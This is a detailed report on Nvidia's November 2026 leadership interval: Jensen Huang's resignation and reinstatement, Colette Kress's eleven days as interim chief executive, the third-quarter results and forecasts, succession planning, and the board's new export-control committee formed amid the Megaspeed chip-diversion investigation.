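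Either of the reported relationships could create a conflict of interest. Megaspeed was an official Nvidia cloud partner with priority access to its chips, according to media reports cited by Reuters, and Huang ran the company that decided who got priority. He also had authority over the vice president's career. Jones did not name the rule he had in mind. When Mollman wrote about the case, Nvidia had not announced any finding that Huang broke a specific policy.

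Nvidia lists additional training and disciplinary measures among the possible consequences of breaking the code, so dismissal is not automatic. The directors could have reprimanded Huang, cut his pay or suspended him until Kim finished. On 11 November they instead accepted his resignation, which was the harshest of the realistic options, and no director voted against it.

One person familiar with the matter told Reuters that Huang addressed employees at an hour-long meeting on 24 November, the day after his reinstatement. He said he had violated some of the code of conduct and had made "some terrible mistakes", according to the same person (AsiaOne, *Nvidia's Huang said he violated code of conduct, source says*, 2026).

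### The terms

Companies also use a Form 8-K to report what they have agreed to pay a departing or incoming chief executive. Nvidia's form lists no severance for Huang, no special treatment of his unvested shares, and no extra pay for Kress or Jones.

When a company appoints a chief executive, SEC rules require it to describe any material pay arrangement it makes, and to say so if the terms are still undecided. Nvidia did neither, which suggests that it had made no new pay arrangement with Kress by 12 November. She presumably stayed on her finance chief's pay for the eleven days she ran the company.

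According to a table republished by Equibles, Kress's existing bonus target for the current fiscal year was 150 percent of her salary, the same as for Nvidia's heads of sales, operations and legal affairs. Huang's target was 200 percent of his salary.

It is less clear whether the gap in his employment cost Huang anything. Unvested shares, which a company promises to an employee who stays long enough, usually lapse when the person leaves. The bonus plan similarly pays only executives who are still employed on the payment date, according to Boardroom Alpha's *Nvidia Corp — Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026). Huang would normally have lost this year's bonus if he had stayed away, but his return may have restored his claim to it.

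The sums would not have influenced him much, because he kept his 3.6 percent of Nvidia when he resigned, a stake worth about $145 billion at a company value of $4 trillion. A payoff would have mattered more to other shareholders, who might reasonably have objected to rewarding someone for leaving over misconduct.

Jones's fee matters even less. Nvidia offered its newest director, Suzanne Nora Johnson, annual pay of $85,000 in cash and $255,000 in stock, plus a one-time stock grant, according to Boardroom Alpha. Chairs often get more than other directors, but any fee was tiny compared with the Nvidia shares Jones already held, so it is unlikely to have affected how he did the job.

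### Colette Kress and Harvey Jones

Kress, who is 59, became Nvidia's chief financial officer in September 2013, after nearly 25 years in finance jobs at technology companies, including Cisco and Microsoft. During her tenure, Nvidia's annual revenue grew from about $4 billion to more than fifty times that in the year to January 2026.

Investors knew Kress well because she speaks on the quarterly results calls. The most urgent task was to present the next results. Revell (2026), in *Colette Kress named Nvidia interim CEO*, pointed out that these were due the following week and that she was the executive best prepared to present them. The results were a record. When Jones announced her appointment, he praised her "deep understanding of our business, customers, operations and financial position". He did not mention technology, but he added that an experienced leadership team would support her.

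Jones, who is 73, used to run Synopsys. Since 2004 he has run Square Wave Ventures, a private firm that manages one family's money. He therefore knew the industry, had led a large company and had time to spare.

He had also sat on Nvidia's board with Huang since 1993. No other director had worked with Huang longer, although Tench Coxe joined in the same year. This history could help in a crisis, since a founder may listen to an old ally when he would fight a stranger. But it also makes him an awkward person to lead the board while it decides whether Huang deserves to come back.

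The obvious alternative was Stephen Neal, who was already the lead independent director and had advised other boards through investigations. Nvidia has not explained why it passed over him, and neither the press release nor the Form 8-K mentions him. The board may have wanted different people to run its meetings and the investigation committee, which Neal was expected to lead. He had also drawn the most opposition of any director in the June vote.

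Nvidia did not explain why it needed a chair only months after telling shareholders it did not need one. Huang had been the public face of the company and its link to the board, so the most likely explanation is that someone had to speak for the directors once he had gone.

### Who held which power

The appointments divided Huang's authority between two people and left one of his roles unfilled. Kress did not become a director, so for the first time Nvidia's board had no executives.

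| Role | Before 11 November | During the interval | After 23 November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running the company | Huang | Kress | Huang |
| Running its finances | Kress | Kress | Kress |
| Leading the board | No chair; Neal as lead independent director | Jones as chair | Jones as chair |
| Management's seat on the board | Huang | Nobody | Huang |

Kress had a chief executive's ordinary authority. She could set priorities, approve spending within the board's limits, and sign for the company. Larger decisions, such as a big acquisition, still needed the directors' approval. The directors could also replace her at any time, and everyone at Nvidia knew they were looking for someone else. An interim chief executive in that position can continue existing plans, but will find it hard to cancel a product or reorganize a division that a successor might want to keep.

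As chair, Jones led the board's meetings, spoke for it in public, and was the natural person for Kress to consult between meetings, but he did not run the business. The ten directors together had the power to hire a permanent chief executive or rehire the old one.

The senior executives below Kress kept their jobs. Ajay Puri ran worldwide sales, Debora Shoquist ran operations and Timothy Teter was general counsel. Ian Buck oversaw Nvidia's work for the largest data centers and for scientific supercomputers. Chips take years to design, and customers order them far in advance, so much of these executives' work did not depend on who was chief executive that week. Disagreements among them were more likely to cause Kress problems. Huang, a founder and engineer with dozens of direct reports, had settled those himself for decades. Kress had been their colleague until the night of 11 November, and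 she would have had to rely on their advice on technical questions.

Huang held no office at Nvidia during his absence. He was still its fourth-largest investor, according to Reuters figures cited by *Human Resources Director*, and he could vote his shares and talk to other shareholders as any investor could.

### One person in two posts

Boards often choose the finance chief as interim chief executive because that person already knows the company's finances, has met its largest investors and has worked with the board for years. At Nvidia, the choice also avoided a contest among the engineers. If the board had promoted one technical leader for a few months, the others might have concluded that they would not get the permanent job and started talking to competitors.

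When Krzanich left Intel, its board set a close precedent by making the finance chief, Bob Swan, interim chief executive. Swan held both posts for seven months before Intel appointed him chief executive permanently.

The drawback of having one person serve as both chief executive and finance chief is that nobody else in management has the rank to object to that person's decisions. A chief executive wants growth and tends to like big deals. A good finance chief asks whether the customer can pay, how the deal will look in the accounts, and what happens if demand falls. When the two posts are separate, the finance chief can take a serious disagreement with the chief executive to the audit committee.

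This check was especially valuable at Nvidia in November 2026 because the company had been financing its customers through investments, commitments and guarantees. Such deals can be sound, but they can also make demand look stronger than it is, because some of the money comes back to Nvidia as sales. Kress told analysts on 17 November that the company was "rigorously evaluating" future deals of this kind. While she held both jobs, she was responsible for deciding whether to make them and for the team that would account for them.

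The SEC inquiry into Nvidia's disclosures made Kress's position more delicate. A finance chief shares responsibility for what a company tells investors, so she was leading Nvidia's response to questions that partly concerned her own department. Nobody has publicly accused her of wrongdoing, but a separate chief executive could have supervised the response more independently.

Some checks remained. The audit committee still met without management when it wanted to, and PwC still had to review the accounts. Nvidia also had a chief accounting officer, Scott Gawel, who reported to Kress and looked after the books day to day. According to Boardroom Alpha, he had taken over from the retiring Donald Robertson on 4 May, so he had been in the job for only six months when Kress took on a second role.

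The quarterly report would have been the clearest test of the double role. Since 2002, US law has required a company's chief executive and finance chief to personally certify each report. They confirm that they have read it, that it contains no important untrue statement as far as they know, and that they have evaluated the company's controls. Knowingly certifying a false report can be a crime. Someone who holds both posts can legally sign for both, but the certification then relies on one person's judgment instead of the usual two.

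Kress signed the Form 8-K of 12 November under all her titles, but she did not certify a quarterly report in both roles, because Nvidia did not file one during the interval. It would probably have filed one if it had kept to its habit of filing on the day of its results. She would then have been the only executive certifying accounts prepared under controls that Nvidia later found to be materially weak. If Huang is in office when Nvidia files the report, he will have to certify it as chief executive. This is better for investors, because he ran the company for the whole quarter and should answer for it.

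Kress's eleven days in both jobs did little visible harm. If the search had taken six months, the board would have needed to fix the problem, most simply by appointing an acting finance chief. It could also have divided the top job, as Intel did after a sudden departure in December 2024, when it made its finance chief and its head of products interim co-chief executives. Pairing Kress with an engineer would have given her technical support and someone of equal rank to disagree with her.

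### Succession planning before the crisis

Richard Reyle, the investment chief of Questar Capital Partners, told CNBC that Nvidia's lack of a succession plan made its stock "uninvestable", according to *Human Resources Director*. However, Nvidia was about to report record revenue, and many investors still owned its shares, which suggests they disagreed.

Reyle may also have been wrong about the plan. Boards seldom publish the names of possible successors because that would annoy the current chief executive and everyone left off the list. But many keep a confidential emergency plan that names someone to take over if the chief executive dies or has to leave at once. Nvidia's board found an interim leader within hours of accepting Huang's resignation. It may have had such a plan, or it may have picked the most obvious person available that night.

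There is less evidence of a longer-term plan. A company that is preparing a successor usually gives that person a visible job, often as president or chief operating officer, and lets investors get used to them. Huang was Nvidia's president as well as its chief executive. The other executives in the bonus plan led finance, sales, operations and legal affairs. None led chip design or software, so Nvidia's published list of top executives included no obvious technical successor.

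Nvidia faced less formal pressure to plan for succession than many companies of its size. The New York Stock Exchange requires listed companies to have guidelines on succession, including in an emergency, but Nasdaq, where Nvidia's shares trade, has no equivalent rule.

Huang was 63 and successful, and he had given no sign of wanting to retire, which made it easy for the board to put off succession planning. That was still a mistake, because a chief executive can fall ill or have an accident at any age. The directors could have seen that Nvidia depended heavily on him without foreseeing a scandal.

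### The search for a successor

In the release that announced the resignation, the board also announced a search for a permanent chief executive and promised to consider candidates from inside and outside the company. It did not name a search firm or set a date. Searches for the head of a large company commonly take several months, especially if the best candidate has to leave another job.

Jones gave more detail on 17 November, when he also ruled out Huang's return. He told analysts that the next chief executive would have to handle "advanced silicon technologies and national security dynamics". Few people have deep experience of both. The second requirement was new, since Huang had grown into the job long before the US government was concerned about who bought GPUs. It suggests that the board was looking for someone the government would trust. Jones also said that the board would choose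 a permanent replacement, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia chairman says board does not intend to reinstate Jensen Huang* (2026). The selection process had already begun, as the Chinese financial site 东方财富网 reported in *英伟达财报电话会* (2026).

No candidate was ever confirmed, and the names that circulated were speculation:

- **Colette Kress.** Analysts had discussed her as a possible successor even before Huang resigned, Reuters reported. She could have moved from interim to permanent chief executive as Swan did at Intel, though she would have had to convince the board that a finance specialist could direct Nvidia's technology.
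- **Ian Buck.** Analysts mentioned him in the same Reuters report, and one of them saw him as a longer-term candidate. He joined Nvidia in 2004 and helped develop CUDA. Nvidia did not confirm that it was considering him, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Names Colette Kress Interim CEO After Huang Resigns* (2026).
- **Tim Cook of Apple.** President Donald Trump declared on social media on 12 November that Cook was the only man for the job. Hanson's account contains no sign that the board had approached Cook or that he was interested. By the following Monday, Trump was telling reporters that he would not mind having Huang back.

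Buck had the strongest technical qualifications of the three, but he had never run a public company and would have taken over Nvidia during several government inquiries. Cook had long experience of running a huge hardware company and dealing with both Washington and Beijing, but he had never led a company that mainly sells AI chips.

On 23 November, six days after Jones had described the ideal candidate, Nvidia announced Huang's reinstatement, so the board never had to choose a new chief executive. In the announcement, Nvidia thanked Kress for her "outstanding service" and confirmed that she was still finance chief and that Jones would remain chair. It did not mention the search for a chief executive, which Huang's return had made pointless, or any plan for who would eventually succeed him. The only search it announced that day was for a chief compliance officer.

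## Running the company under Colette Kress

Colette Kress had been interim chief executive for five days when Nvidia reported its third-quarter results on Tuesday 17 November 2026. The results and the analyst call were the main public events of her time in charge. Otherwise, Nvidia mostly carried on with plans Jensen Huang had approved before he left.

### A record quarter from before the interval

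Nvidia took in $115.8 billion in the quarter, 103 percent more than a year earlier. Its net income roughly doubled to $65.3 billion, according to Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026). *Business as usual for Nvidia as it beats expectations* (Wheatley, 2026) compares the main figures with Wall Street analysts' forecasts.

| | Nvidia | Analysts' estimate |
|---|---|---|
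| Third-quarter revenue | $115.8 billion | $109.1 billion |
| Third-quarter data center revenue | $107.6 billion | $101.9 billion |
| Third-quarter earnings per share, leaving out stock pay and some other costs | $2.68 | $2.48 |
| Forecast for fourth-quarter revenue | $130 billion | $125.1 billion |

The third-quarter results do not reflect Kress's leadership of the company, because Huang was still chief executive when the quarter ended on 25 October, four days before the first press report about Alice Huang. Kress contributed to the results as his chief financial officer.

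Kress took over a company with more room for mistakes than most companies have ever had. Nvidia's gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct costs of making its products, was 74.8 percent. That left about $87 billion for research, staff and other operating expenses, and Nvidia spent only $9.2 billion on them.

Nvidia's data center business grew fastest among its smaller customers. The largest cloud and internet companies (hyperscalers) bought $60.1 billion of data center products, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026), a summary of the Form 8-K that came with the results. AI cloud firms, manufacturers and other businesses bought $47.5 billion, almost three times as much as a year earlier, and accounted for more than half of the growth in data center sales. Some of these buyers, such as CoreWeave and Nebius, are young companies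 that borrow heavily to buy chips, and Nvidia has invested in both. Kress therefore took over a business whose growth came increasingly from customers with less money of their own.

### The forecasts

Nvidia's forecasts are better evidence about Huang's absence because Kress was in charge when the company issued them. The most important one was for fiscal 2028, the year that ends in January 2028. Nvidia had published its first forecast for a whole year ahead on 26 August, under Huang (Gerut, 2026, *Nvidia gave its first-ever year-ahead forecast*). It predicted that revenue would grow 70 percent, to about $100 billion more than analysts expected.

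Kress raised that forecast to about 75 percent. Investors had wondered before the November call whether she would drop it, Wheatley wrote. She could have done so without much embarrassment, since a new chief executive often wants time to review a predecessor's promises.

Nvidia is on course for more than $400 billion of revenue in fiscal 2027, so the extra five points are worth over $20 billion. Growth of 75 percent would add more than $300 billion of sales in a single year, compared with total revenue of $216 billion in fiscal 2026.

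Kress had a reason to sound confident, since a lower forecast would have confirmed fears about Huang's departure. But she also had reasons to be careful. The Wall Street Journal had reported that day that the SEC was looking at whether Nvidia had misled investors, which made it especially risky to publish a number she did not believe. As finance chief, she would also still have to explain any shortfall long after someone else became chief executive.

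The higher forecast is decent evidence that Nvidia's large customers had not started cancelling orders, because Kress would have seen big cancellations by 17 November. The forecast is much weaker evidence about what those customers would have done after six months without Huang.

Some of the additional growth may also come from higher prices. *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (Shilov, 2026) reports that rising costs had led Nvidia to revise its pricing for fiscal 2028. If Nvidia is charging more per system, it can raise its revenue forecast without expecting to sell more systems.

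Nvidia forecast fourth-quarter sales of $130 billion, plus or minus 3 percent. Even the bottom of that range, $126.1 billion, was above what analysts expected (Oreskovic, 2026, *Nvidia says Q4 sales—the first Jensen-free quarter—will beat Wall Street targets*).

Nvidia's fourth-quarter revenue forecast of $130 billion was 12 percent more than its third-quarter revenue, but the fourth quarter has 14 weeks instead of the usual 13, so revenue per week would rise only about 4 percent. Nvidia also expected its gross margin to fall to between 71 and 72 percent. Gross profit would therefore be about $6.6 billion a week, almost exactly the same as in the third quarter, though Nvidia may well do better than it forecast.

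Huang's departure probably did not cause this. Nvidia agrees on prices with its suppliers and customers long before delivery, and it issued the margin forecast only six days after he resigned.

Huang was out of office for 12 of the 98 days in Nvidia's fourth quarter, which runs from 26 October 2026 to 31 January 2027, so the quarter's results will be of almost no use in judging Kress's leadership. The headline on Oreskovic's article called it "the first Jensen-free quarter", which was reasonable on 17 November but turned out to be wrong.

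### Kress on the earnings call

A few hours after Huang publicly offered to come back, Harvey Jones opened the call by ruling out his return and any questions about his resignation. Kress, who was only the temporary chief executive, then had to present the company's future.

"Our ambition will not change," Kress said in her first minute on the earnings call, according to Kerravala (2026), in *What we learned from Nvidia's first earnings call without Jensen Huang*. She stumbled at first over her prepared remarks but grew more assured as the call went on, according to BNN Bloomberg's *'Business as usual'* (2026), a Reuters report. Hinchliffe (2026), in *Colette Kress on first Nvidia earnings call without Jensen Huang*, chose the line "We've got this" for her headline.

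Vivek Arya of Bank of America asked Kress about keeping staff and what could change during the leadership transition. She praised Nvidia's leaders for having "stood up so strongly over the last week" and said that "from a business perspective, it's business as usual".

That was a fair description of orders and production, but not of the company as a whole. The day before the call, the Commerce and Justice departments had confirmed a criminal investigation of Megaspeed, a company Nvidia had supplied. Nvidia also could not file its quarterly report on the usual day.

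Kress promised to be "disciplined in how we commit capital" and said Nvidia was reviewing future investments, commitments and guarantees. Shilov reported that Nvidia's commitments to suppliers and customers had reached $540 billion. Suppliers accounted for $390 billion, which leaves about $150 billion for customers.

This was the clearest hint that Kress might run Nvidia differently from Huang. Her only explanation for the review was that "a lot of things have changed over this last quarter", which could refer to the size of the deals, the state of the market or the scandal. Without a limit on new deals or a list of cancelled ones, outsiders could not check whether she was keeping her promise.

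The pledge could also have made her growth forecast harder to meet. Nvidia's financing helps younger cloud companies buy its chips, and their purchases were growing much faster than those of the hyperscalers. Stricter financing would leave Nvidia less exposed if one of these companies failed, but it might also reduce sales. Kress may have believed that demand was strong enough for other lenders to step in, but her time in charge ended before she could find out.

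Kress admitted that there were "diverse opinions" among employees but said they were "committed to doing their life's work" at Nvidia, Kerravala wrote. Some employees were openly asking for Huang to come back. Her admission was candid for an earnings call, where the chief executive of a company in trouble does not usually volunteer that the staff disagree.

According to Hanson, she also said that Nvidia would look after its workers during the transition "to make sure that they are safe". It is not clear whether she meant their jobs, their pay or something else. Pay was a concern because Nvidia gives its engineers much of their compensation in shares, and the share price had fallen by more than a third in a month. Competitors could offer to make up the loss. Neither Hanson nor Kerravala said how many employees had resigned, though a count covering only five days would not have meant much.

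Kress disclosed that Nvidia had sold $2.4 billion of Hopper chips to China under US licences in the third quarter. Hopper is an older generation of data center chips, first announced in 2022. According to Hanson, Kress said Nvidia had since stopped these shipments and had not included any more of them in its forecasts.

The money was only about 2 percent of quarterly revenue, so Nvidia could easily do without it. The halt mattered more politically, because Huang had personally lobbied President Donald Trump to allow advanced chip sales to China, and Nvidia was now telling investors that the trade had stopped. Kress did not explain why in her statement. Beijing, Washington or Nvidia itself could each have stopped it. Beijing had been restricting imports of Nvidia's products, Washington controls the licences, and Nvidia had good reason to avoid new shipments to China during a spy scandal.

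### What the analysts did not ask

*Nvidia chair closes the door on Jensen Huang comeback* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that none of the eight analysts asked about Megaspeed, Nvidia's sales through Singapore or the SEC inquiry. Arya's question about the transition came closest. The others asked about margins, next year's outlook and Nvidia's financing of its customers.

Jones's ban only partly explains this. It covered the circumstances of Huang's resignation and the board's investigation, but an analyst could still have asked how Nvidia checks where its chips end up, or how much of its revenue depends on data centers in Southeast Asia. Kress might have declined to answer, but investors would have learned something from that too.

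The format discouraged such questions. Nvidia allowed each analyst only one, and analysts are paid to forecast profits. An analyst who asks about a subject the company will probably refuse to discuss gets nothing to use in a forecast, and may worry about getting a turn next time. Their choices were understandable, and several of the questions were good, particularly on customer financing, which was a serious risk.

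Still, the call mostly tested Kress on subjects she had handled for thirteen years as finance chief. The hardest part of her new job was keeping the trust of the US government while it investigated one of Nvidia's former customers. Investors learned very little about how she would do that, apart from the national security committee the board had announced earlier that day.

### Products and suppliers

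During Huang's absence, Nvidia's main job was to deliver Vera Rubin, its newest generation of data center systems. The flagship version, the NVL72, connects 72 GPUs in one cabinet so they can work as a single computer. Shilov reported that Vera Rubin brought in $20 billion in its first quarter on sale. CoreWeave, Nebius, Google, Microsoft and Oracle were receiving the systems by 17 November.

Hyperscalers got Vera Rubin running in about a month, half the time they had needed for its predecessor, Grace Blackwell, according to Kerravala. This was an achievement for Nvidia's engineers, since customers earn revenue from the systems sooner when installation is faster. The change of leadership did not contribute to this, because Nvidia had designed the systems years before. It had also already set the order of its next products, with Vera Rubin Ultra due in 2027 and Feynman in 2028.

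Nvidia's supply commitments, the money it has promised to the companies that make its chips, memory and other parts, are the best indication of its plans. They rose from $279 billion to $390 billion. At the rate Nvidia was spending on production in the third quarter, $390 billion would last more than three years, but the company expects to grow much faster than that rate implies. Kress said some supply agreements run to the end of the decade.

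Such promises are valuable when parts are scarce, because competitors cannot buy factory capacity that Nvidia has already reserved, but they are dangerous if demand falls. Nvidia faced this problem on a small scale in the spring of 2025, when new US export controls stopped it from selling the H20 in China and it took a $4.5 billion charge for unsold stock and parts it had agreed to buy.

Nvidia probably made the extra $111 billion in supply commitments under Huang, before Kress took over. Companies normally report commitments as they stood on the last day of the quarter, which in this case was 25 October. Kress stood by the contracts, but she had little choice, because getting out of long-term supply contracts takes much longer than eleven days.

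Leaders of TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures Nvidia's most advanced chips, visited Nvidia's offices in the week of the results. Kress cited the visit as a sign of support, and it probably was. But TSMC also builds factories partly based on Nvidia's orders, so its managers would have wanted to meet whoever was now responsible for those orders. They may also have planned the trip before Huang resigned.

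### Customers, departures and a late report

Kress told analysts that Nvidia had been in touch with customers, suppliers and partners, and that "they're all 100% behind us". Any chief executive in her position would have said the same. The claim was slightly too strong, because at least one buyer was holding back a purchase in the days around Huang's resignation, according to the resellers Martin interviewed. No public evidence of a wider problem appeared, and Nvidia's raised forecast makes one unlikely.

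Kress's senior managers stayed when she took over. Nvidia later referred to a "former executive" in connection with the board's investigation, so someone senior had left by early December, though not necessarily during Huang's absence.

The one visible failure was the quarterly report, which Nvidia did not file with its results on 17 November. The delay looked harmless then because the legal deadline was more than two weeks away. On 1 December, with Huang back in office, Kress told a UBS conference that Nvidia was "well into completing" the report. Three days later, Nvidia missed the deadline for the first time since September 2006, according to Inquisitr's *Nvidia delays quarterly report over Jensen Huang probe, shares fall 7.8%* (2026).

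Kress's remark on 1 December suggests that she either did not yet know how serious the problem was or expected to solve it within days. Either would be a concern in a finance chief, and makes her assurances on 17 November a little less convincing. The remark does not show that she misled anyone, because a report can be nearly finished and then stop when lawyers or auditors find something. The third-quarter figures remain provisional until Nvidia files the report, although nobody has publicly identified an error in them.

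### Which decisions belonged to the interval

Nvidia published a lot of news on 17 November, which makes the interim period look busier than it was. The table separates what Nvidia had already started under Huang from what probably began after he left.

| Action | What the dates suggest |
|---|---|
| Vera Rubin deliveries and the product plan to 2028 | Already under way |
| Purchase of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI models | Already under way; Kerravala wrote about the deal on 3 September |
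| $150 billion more for buying back shares | The board approved it in September |
| $111 billion of additional supply commitments | Probably signed by 25 October |
| End of licensed Hopper shipments to China | Unclear; Kress disclosed it on 17 November |
| Revised pricing for fiscal 2028 | Unclear, but probably in preparation for some time |
| Higher growth forecast for fiscal 2028 | Settled in the interval, using earlier orders |
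| Review of investments in and guarantees for customers | Announced in the interval; may have begun earlier |
| Postponement of the quarterly report | Probably decided in the interval |
| Hiring of a search firm to find a chief executive | The board did this in the interval |

The forecast is the most important thing Kress can reasonably claim as her own, though she relied on orders that customers had placed under Huang. She announced no new chip, large acquisition or reorganization. This was sensible for someone in a temporary post, and Huang, who had made most of the existing plans, ended up succeeding her.

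Nvidia could have paused its share buybacks to save cash during the investigations, or put the Hugging Face purchase on hold, but it chose to continue with both. It also kept its regular dividend of 25 cents a share, which costs about $6 billion a quarter. With $65 billion of quarterly profit, it could afford to do so, and a sudden pause might have convinced investors that the company was hiding something worse.

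### How far Nvidia depends on one person

Huang's absence rules out the most extreme view of Nvidia's dependence on him. If the company had needed him for its daily work, some damage should have appeared quickly, such as suppliers asking for different terms, customers delaying orders on a large scale, or whole engineering teams leaving. None of this happened in public. Jake Behan of the investment firm Direxion told Reuters that Nvidia had shown that "the AI story can be bigger than Jensen Huang".

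Behan was talking about demand for AI, which was unlikely to disappear because one executive left. Kerravala more carefully concluded that Nvidia had made a convincing case that it could carry out its plans without its founder, but had not shown who would set its future direction. His conclusion seems right, because Nvidia works on several generations of chips at once, and the one due in 2028 already had a name when Huang left. A bad choice by his successor might not have affected sales until 2029 or later.

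People also had good reasons to wait. The campaign for Huang's return began within days, and the board was still looking for a permanent chief executive. An engineer who would have left Nvidia if Huang had gone for good had no need to resign by 23 November. Customers had no need to switch by then either, and few could have replaced their Nvidia systems quickly anyway. Those eleven days may have been calm partly because people expected him back.

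Huang's absence coincided with a spy scandal, a criminal investigation of a former customer and a reported SEC inquiry. If Nvidia had struggled, nobody could have said how much of the trouble came from his absence and how much came from these other problems. A founder who retires after preparing a successor would leave under much better conditions.

Apple had a longer test in 2009, when Steve Jobs took medical leave for almost six months and Tim Cook ran the company. Apple released a new iPhone on schedule during his leave. But Jobs had said he would be back, and the phone was in development before he left, so even six months mostly showed that Cook could run Apple's operations. Investors couldn't tell how Apple would do without Jobs until he had left permanently and Cook had to choose new products himself.

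At Nvidia, the equivalent test would have been a decision that Huang had not already made. Kress might have had to choose between two teams' designs for the chip after Feynman, decide which customers should get scarce systems first, or persuade a hostile Commerce Department to grant a licence. Huang had handled such matters personally for years, and none is known to have needed resolving between 12 and 23 November.

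Much of the debate in November was about whether Nvidia could manage without Huang, but the company's late-filing notice of 4 December concerns a problem from when he was there. According to Inquisitr, Nvidia traced the weakness in its controls partly to senior managers who had not reported their relationships as its policy requires. The company had depended on its most powerful people to report on themselves.

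## The new committee on national security and export controls

On 17 November 2026, five days after announcing Jensen Huang's resignation, Nvidia's board set up a standing committee to oversee export controls and national security. The committee remained in place after Huang returned, but by the end of the month Nvidia had decided that several of the executives responsible for compliance and security would report to him.

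### The Megaspeed case

Megaspeed acquired nearly $12 billion of advanced AI chips from Nvidia between March 2024 and June 2025, according to a letter to Huang, published by the Senate Finance Committee (2026), that cites The Wall Street Journal. Selling AI chips to a company in Singapore can be legal, but diversion, which means sending the chips on to China or another restricted buyer without the required US licence, is a crime.

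On 16 November, the Commerce and Justice departments confirmed a criminal investigation of Megaspeed. They seldom comment on open cases, but they wanted to correct what they called inaccurate reporting. Their joint statement, published by the Department of Justice (2026), gives this sequence:

- **2024:** Commerce opens an investigation after its monitoring picks up suspicious activity.
- **May 2025:** Its investigators ask Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed.
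- **June 2025:** Nvidia puts Megaspeed on its "no sell" list.
- **June 2025:** Commerce agents and Singaporean police visit Megaspeed to check on the chips, and interview Alice Huang, then its chief executive.
- **After the visit:** The Justice Department takes the lead in a criminal investigation.

Commerce had paused its own inquiry at the Justice Department's request, and nobody had reported charges against Nvidia or Megaspeed by 11 November, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Commerce Pauses Megaspeed Inquiry After Justice Department Request* (2026).

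The Information reported that Megaspeed and its Malaysian subsidiary had moved at least $7.5 billion of chips to China, according to Rogelberg (2026), in *Nvidia abruptly changed how it reported revenue in Singapore last year*. If both figures are right, that is more than 60 percent of what Megaspeed bought. Megaspeed has denied wrongdoing. Singapore began its own investigation in February 2025 and did not find enough evidence of espionage, but it barred Alice Huang from returning to the country.

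Jensen Huang told the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December that Nvidia had stopped selling to Megaspeed after inspecting its data centers. According to *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026), he said Megaspeed had seemed unwilling to let Nvidia examine "some of the boxes". He accepted that people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips into China, but did not believe that Megaspeed had done so. Nvidia was worried enough to cut off a customer worth billions of dollars, so it is odd that Huang says he never concluded the customer was diverting chips. He may mean that Nvidia had suspicions but no proof.

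The Commerce Department noticed something suspicious in 2024. Nvidia kept selling until June 2025, a month after investigators had asked for its records. It has not said when its directors first heard about the problem.

Jensen Huang's relationship with Alice Huang made this worse. The Straits Times published a photograph with Chee (2026), *Nvidia's CEO probe and Singapore ties*, that shows the two at a restaurant in Taipei on 22 May 2025, the month of the records request. No public evidence shows that he interfered with Nvidia's checks on Megaspeed, but an employee who wanted to stop those sales would have needed a way to reach the directors without going through him.

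### Singapore on the bill

Nvidia used to publish a breakdown of its revenue by where it billed customers. On that measure, Singapore accounted for about $23.6 billion, or 18 percent of revenue, in the fiscal year that ended in January 2025, up from $6.8 billion the year before. In the quarter to July 2025, it accounted for $10.2 billion, or 22 percent.

Nvidia said in the same filings that customers used Singapore "to centralize invoicing" and that the products almost always went elsewhere. In the year to January 2025, shipments to Singapore were less than 2 percent of revenue, or about $2.6 billion, so at least $21 billion of products billed there must have gone to other countries.

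Chips can be billed in one country and sent to another for innocent reasons. If an American cloud company's purchasing office in Singapore orders chips for a data center in Malaysia, the sale counts as Singaporean by billing address, American by headquarters and Malaysian by destination. According to Lichtenberg, Nvidia said that more than 99 percent of the controlled data center chips billed to Singapore in the July 2025 quarter were for customers based in the United States.

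That claim is hard to reconcile with the Megaspeed figures. It leaves at most about $100 million for everyone else in the quarter, while Megaspeed bought an average of about $750 million of chips a month until June. Megaspeed may have almost stopped buying by then, or the claim may have been wrong. Megaspeed may also have bought most of its chips inside servers made by other companies, many of them in Taiwan. Nvidia would then have billed those companies, and the $10.2 billion would include very little of Megaspeed's business.

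In the next quarter, Nvidia switched to reporting revenue by the location of customers' headquarters, which it called "a better representation of the geographic profile of our revenue". The report no longer listed Singapore separately. Shiva Rajgopal, an accounting professor at Columbia Business School, warned Rogelberg that public information cannot show whether Megaspeed had anything to do with the change.

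The new method has some merit because it removes American companies' orders from the Singapore total, leaving business with companies based in Singapore, such as Megaspeed. A Singapore line on this basis would have been more useful to investors than the old one, but Nvidia left Singapore in "Other", perhaps because the remaining sum was too small to list.

Huang defended the change badly at the Senate hearing. He said it helped shareholders understand where Nvidia's chips "were being shipped to", according to Prokerala's *US Senator seeks 'complete accounting' of Nvidia chips shipped to Southeast Asia* (2026). But the location of a customer's headquarters does not show where its chips go, as former SEC lawyer John Reed Stark pointed out in EconoTimes' *Former SEC Lawyer Challenges Huang Over Nvidia's Singapore Filing* (2026). When a senator brought up the 22 percent, Huang replied, "It has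 never been 22 percent." Nvidia had published that figure for sales billed to Singapore, so his denial was true only of chips shipped there.

The Financial Times reported a much larger number, $104 billion of external revenue for Nvidia's Singapore business in 2025, up 72 percent, according to Slashdot's *Nvidia Stopped Disclosing Singapore Sales As Revenues Hit $104 Billion* (2026). This must be a different measure, since it implies about $60 billion the year before, far more than Nvidia ever reported billing to Singapore. It may be the revenue that Nvidia's Singapore subsidiary records.

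None of these figures shows where the chips ended up. Tim Scott, the Senate Banking Committee's chairman, asked Nvidia for a full account of its sales and shipments to Southeast Asia, and Huang agreed to supply one. The senators who wrote the 2 December letter wanted a breakdown by product and final destination no later than 14 December.

### The committee of 17 November

The board's new National Security and Export Control Oversight Committee has three members, all independent directors. It oversees Nvidia's national security policies, its compliance with export controls and its wider trade risks.

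Suzanne Nora Johnson, the former Goldman Sachs vice chairman, leads the committee. She was a sensible choice because she joined the board in July 2026, more than a year after Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed, so she has no past decisions about those sales to defend. Stephen Neal, a lawyer experienced in corporate investigations, and John Dabiri, an engineer who can follow a technical argument about chips, also sit on it. Both were directors the whole time Megaspeed was buying from Nvidia. Neal was also expected to lead the separate investigation committee.

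None of the three has a published background in export control or intelligence, so the board planned to bring in outside experts in law, national security and trade. Nvidia said that by 23 November the committee was "engaging counsel" with national security experience, who would hire specialist advisers. The company did not name them.

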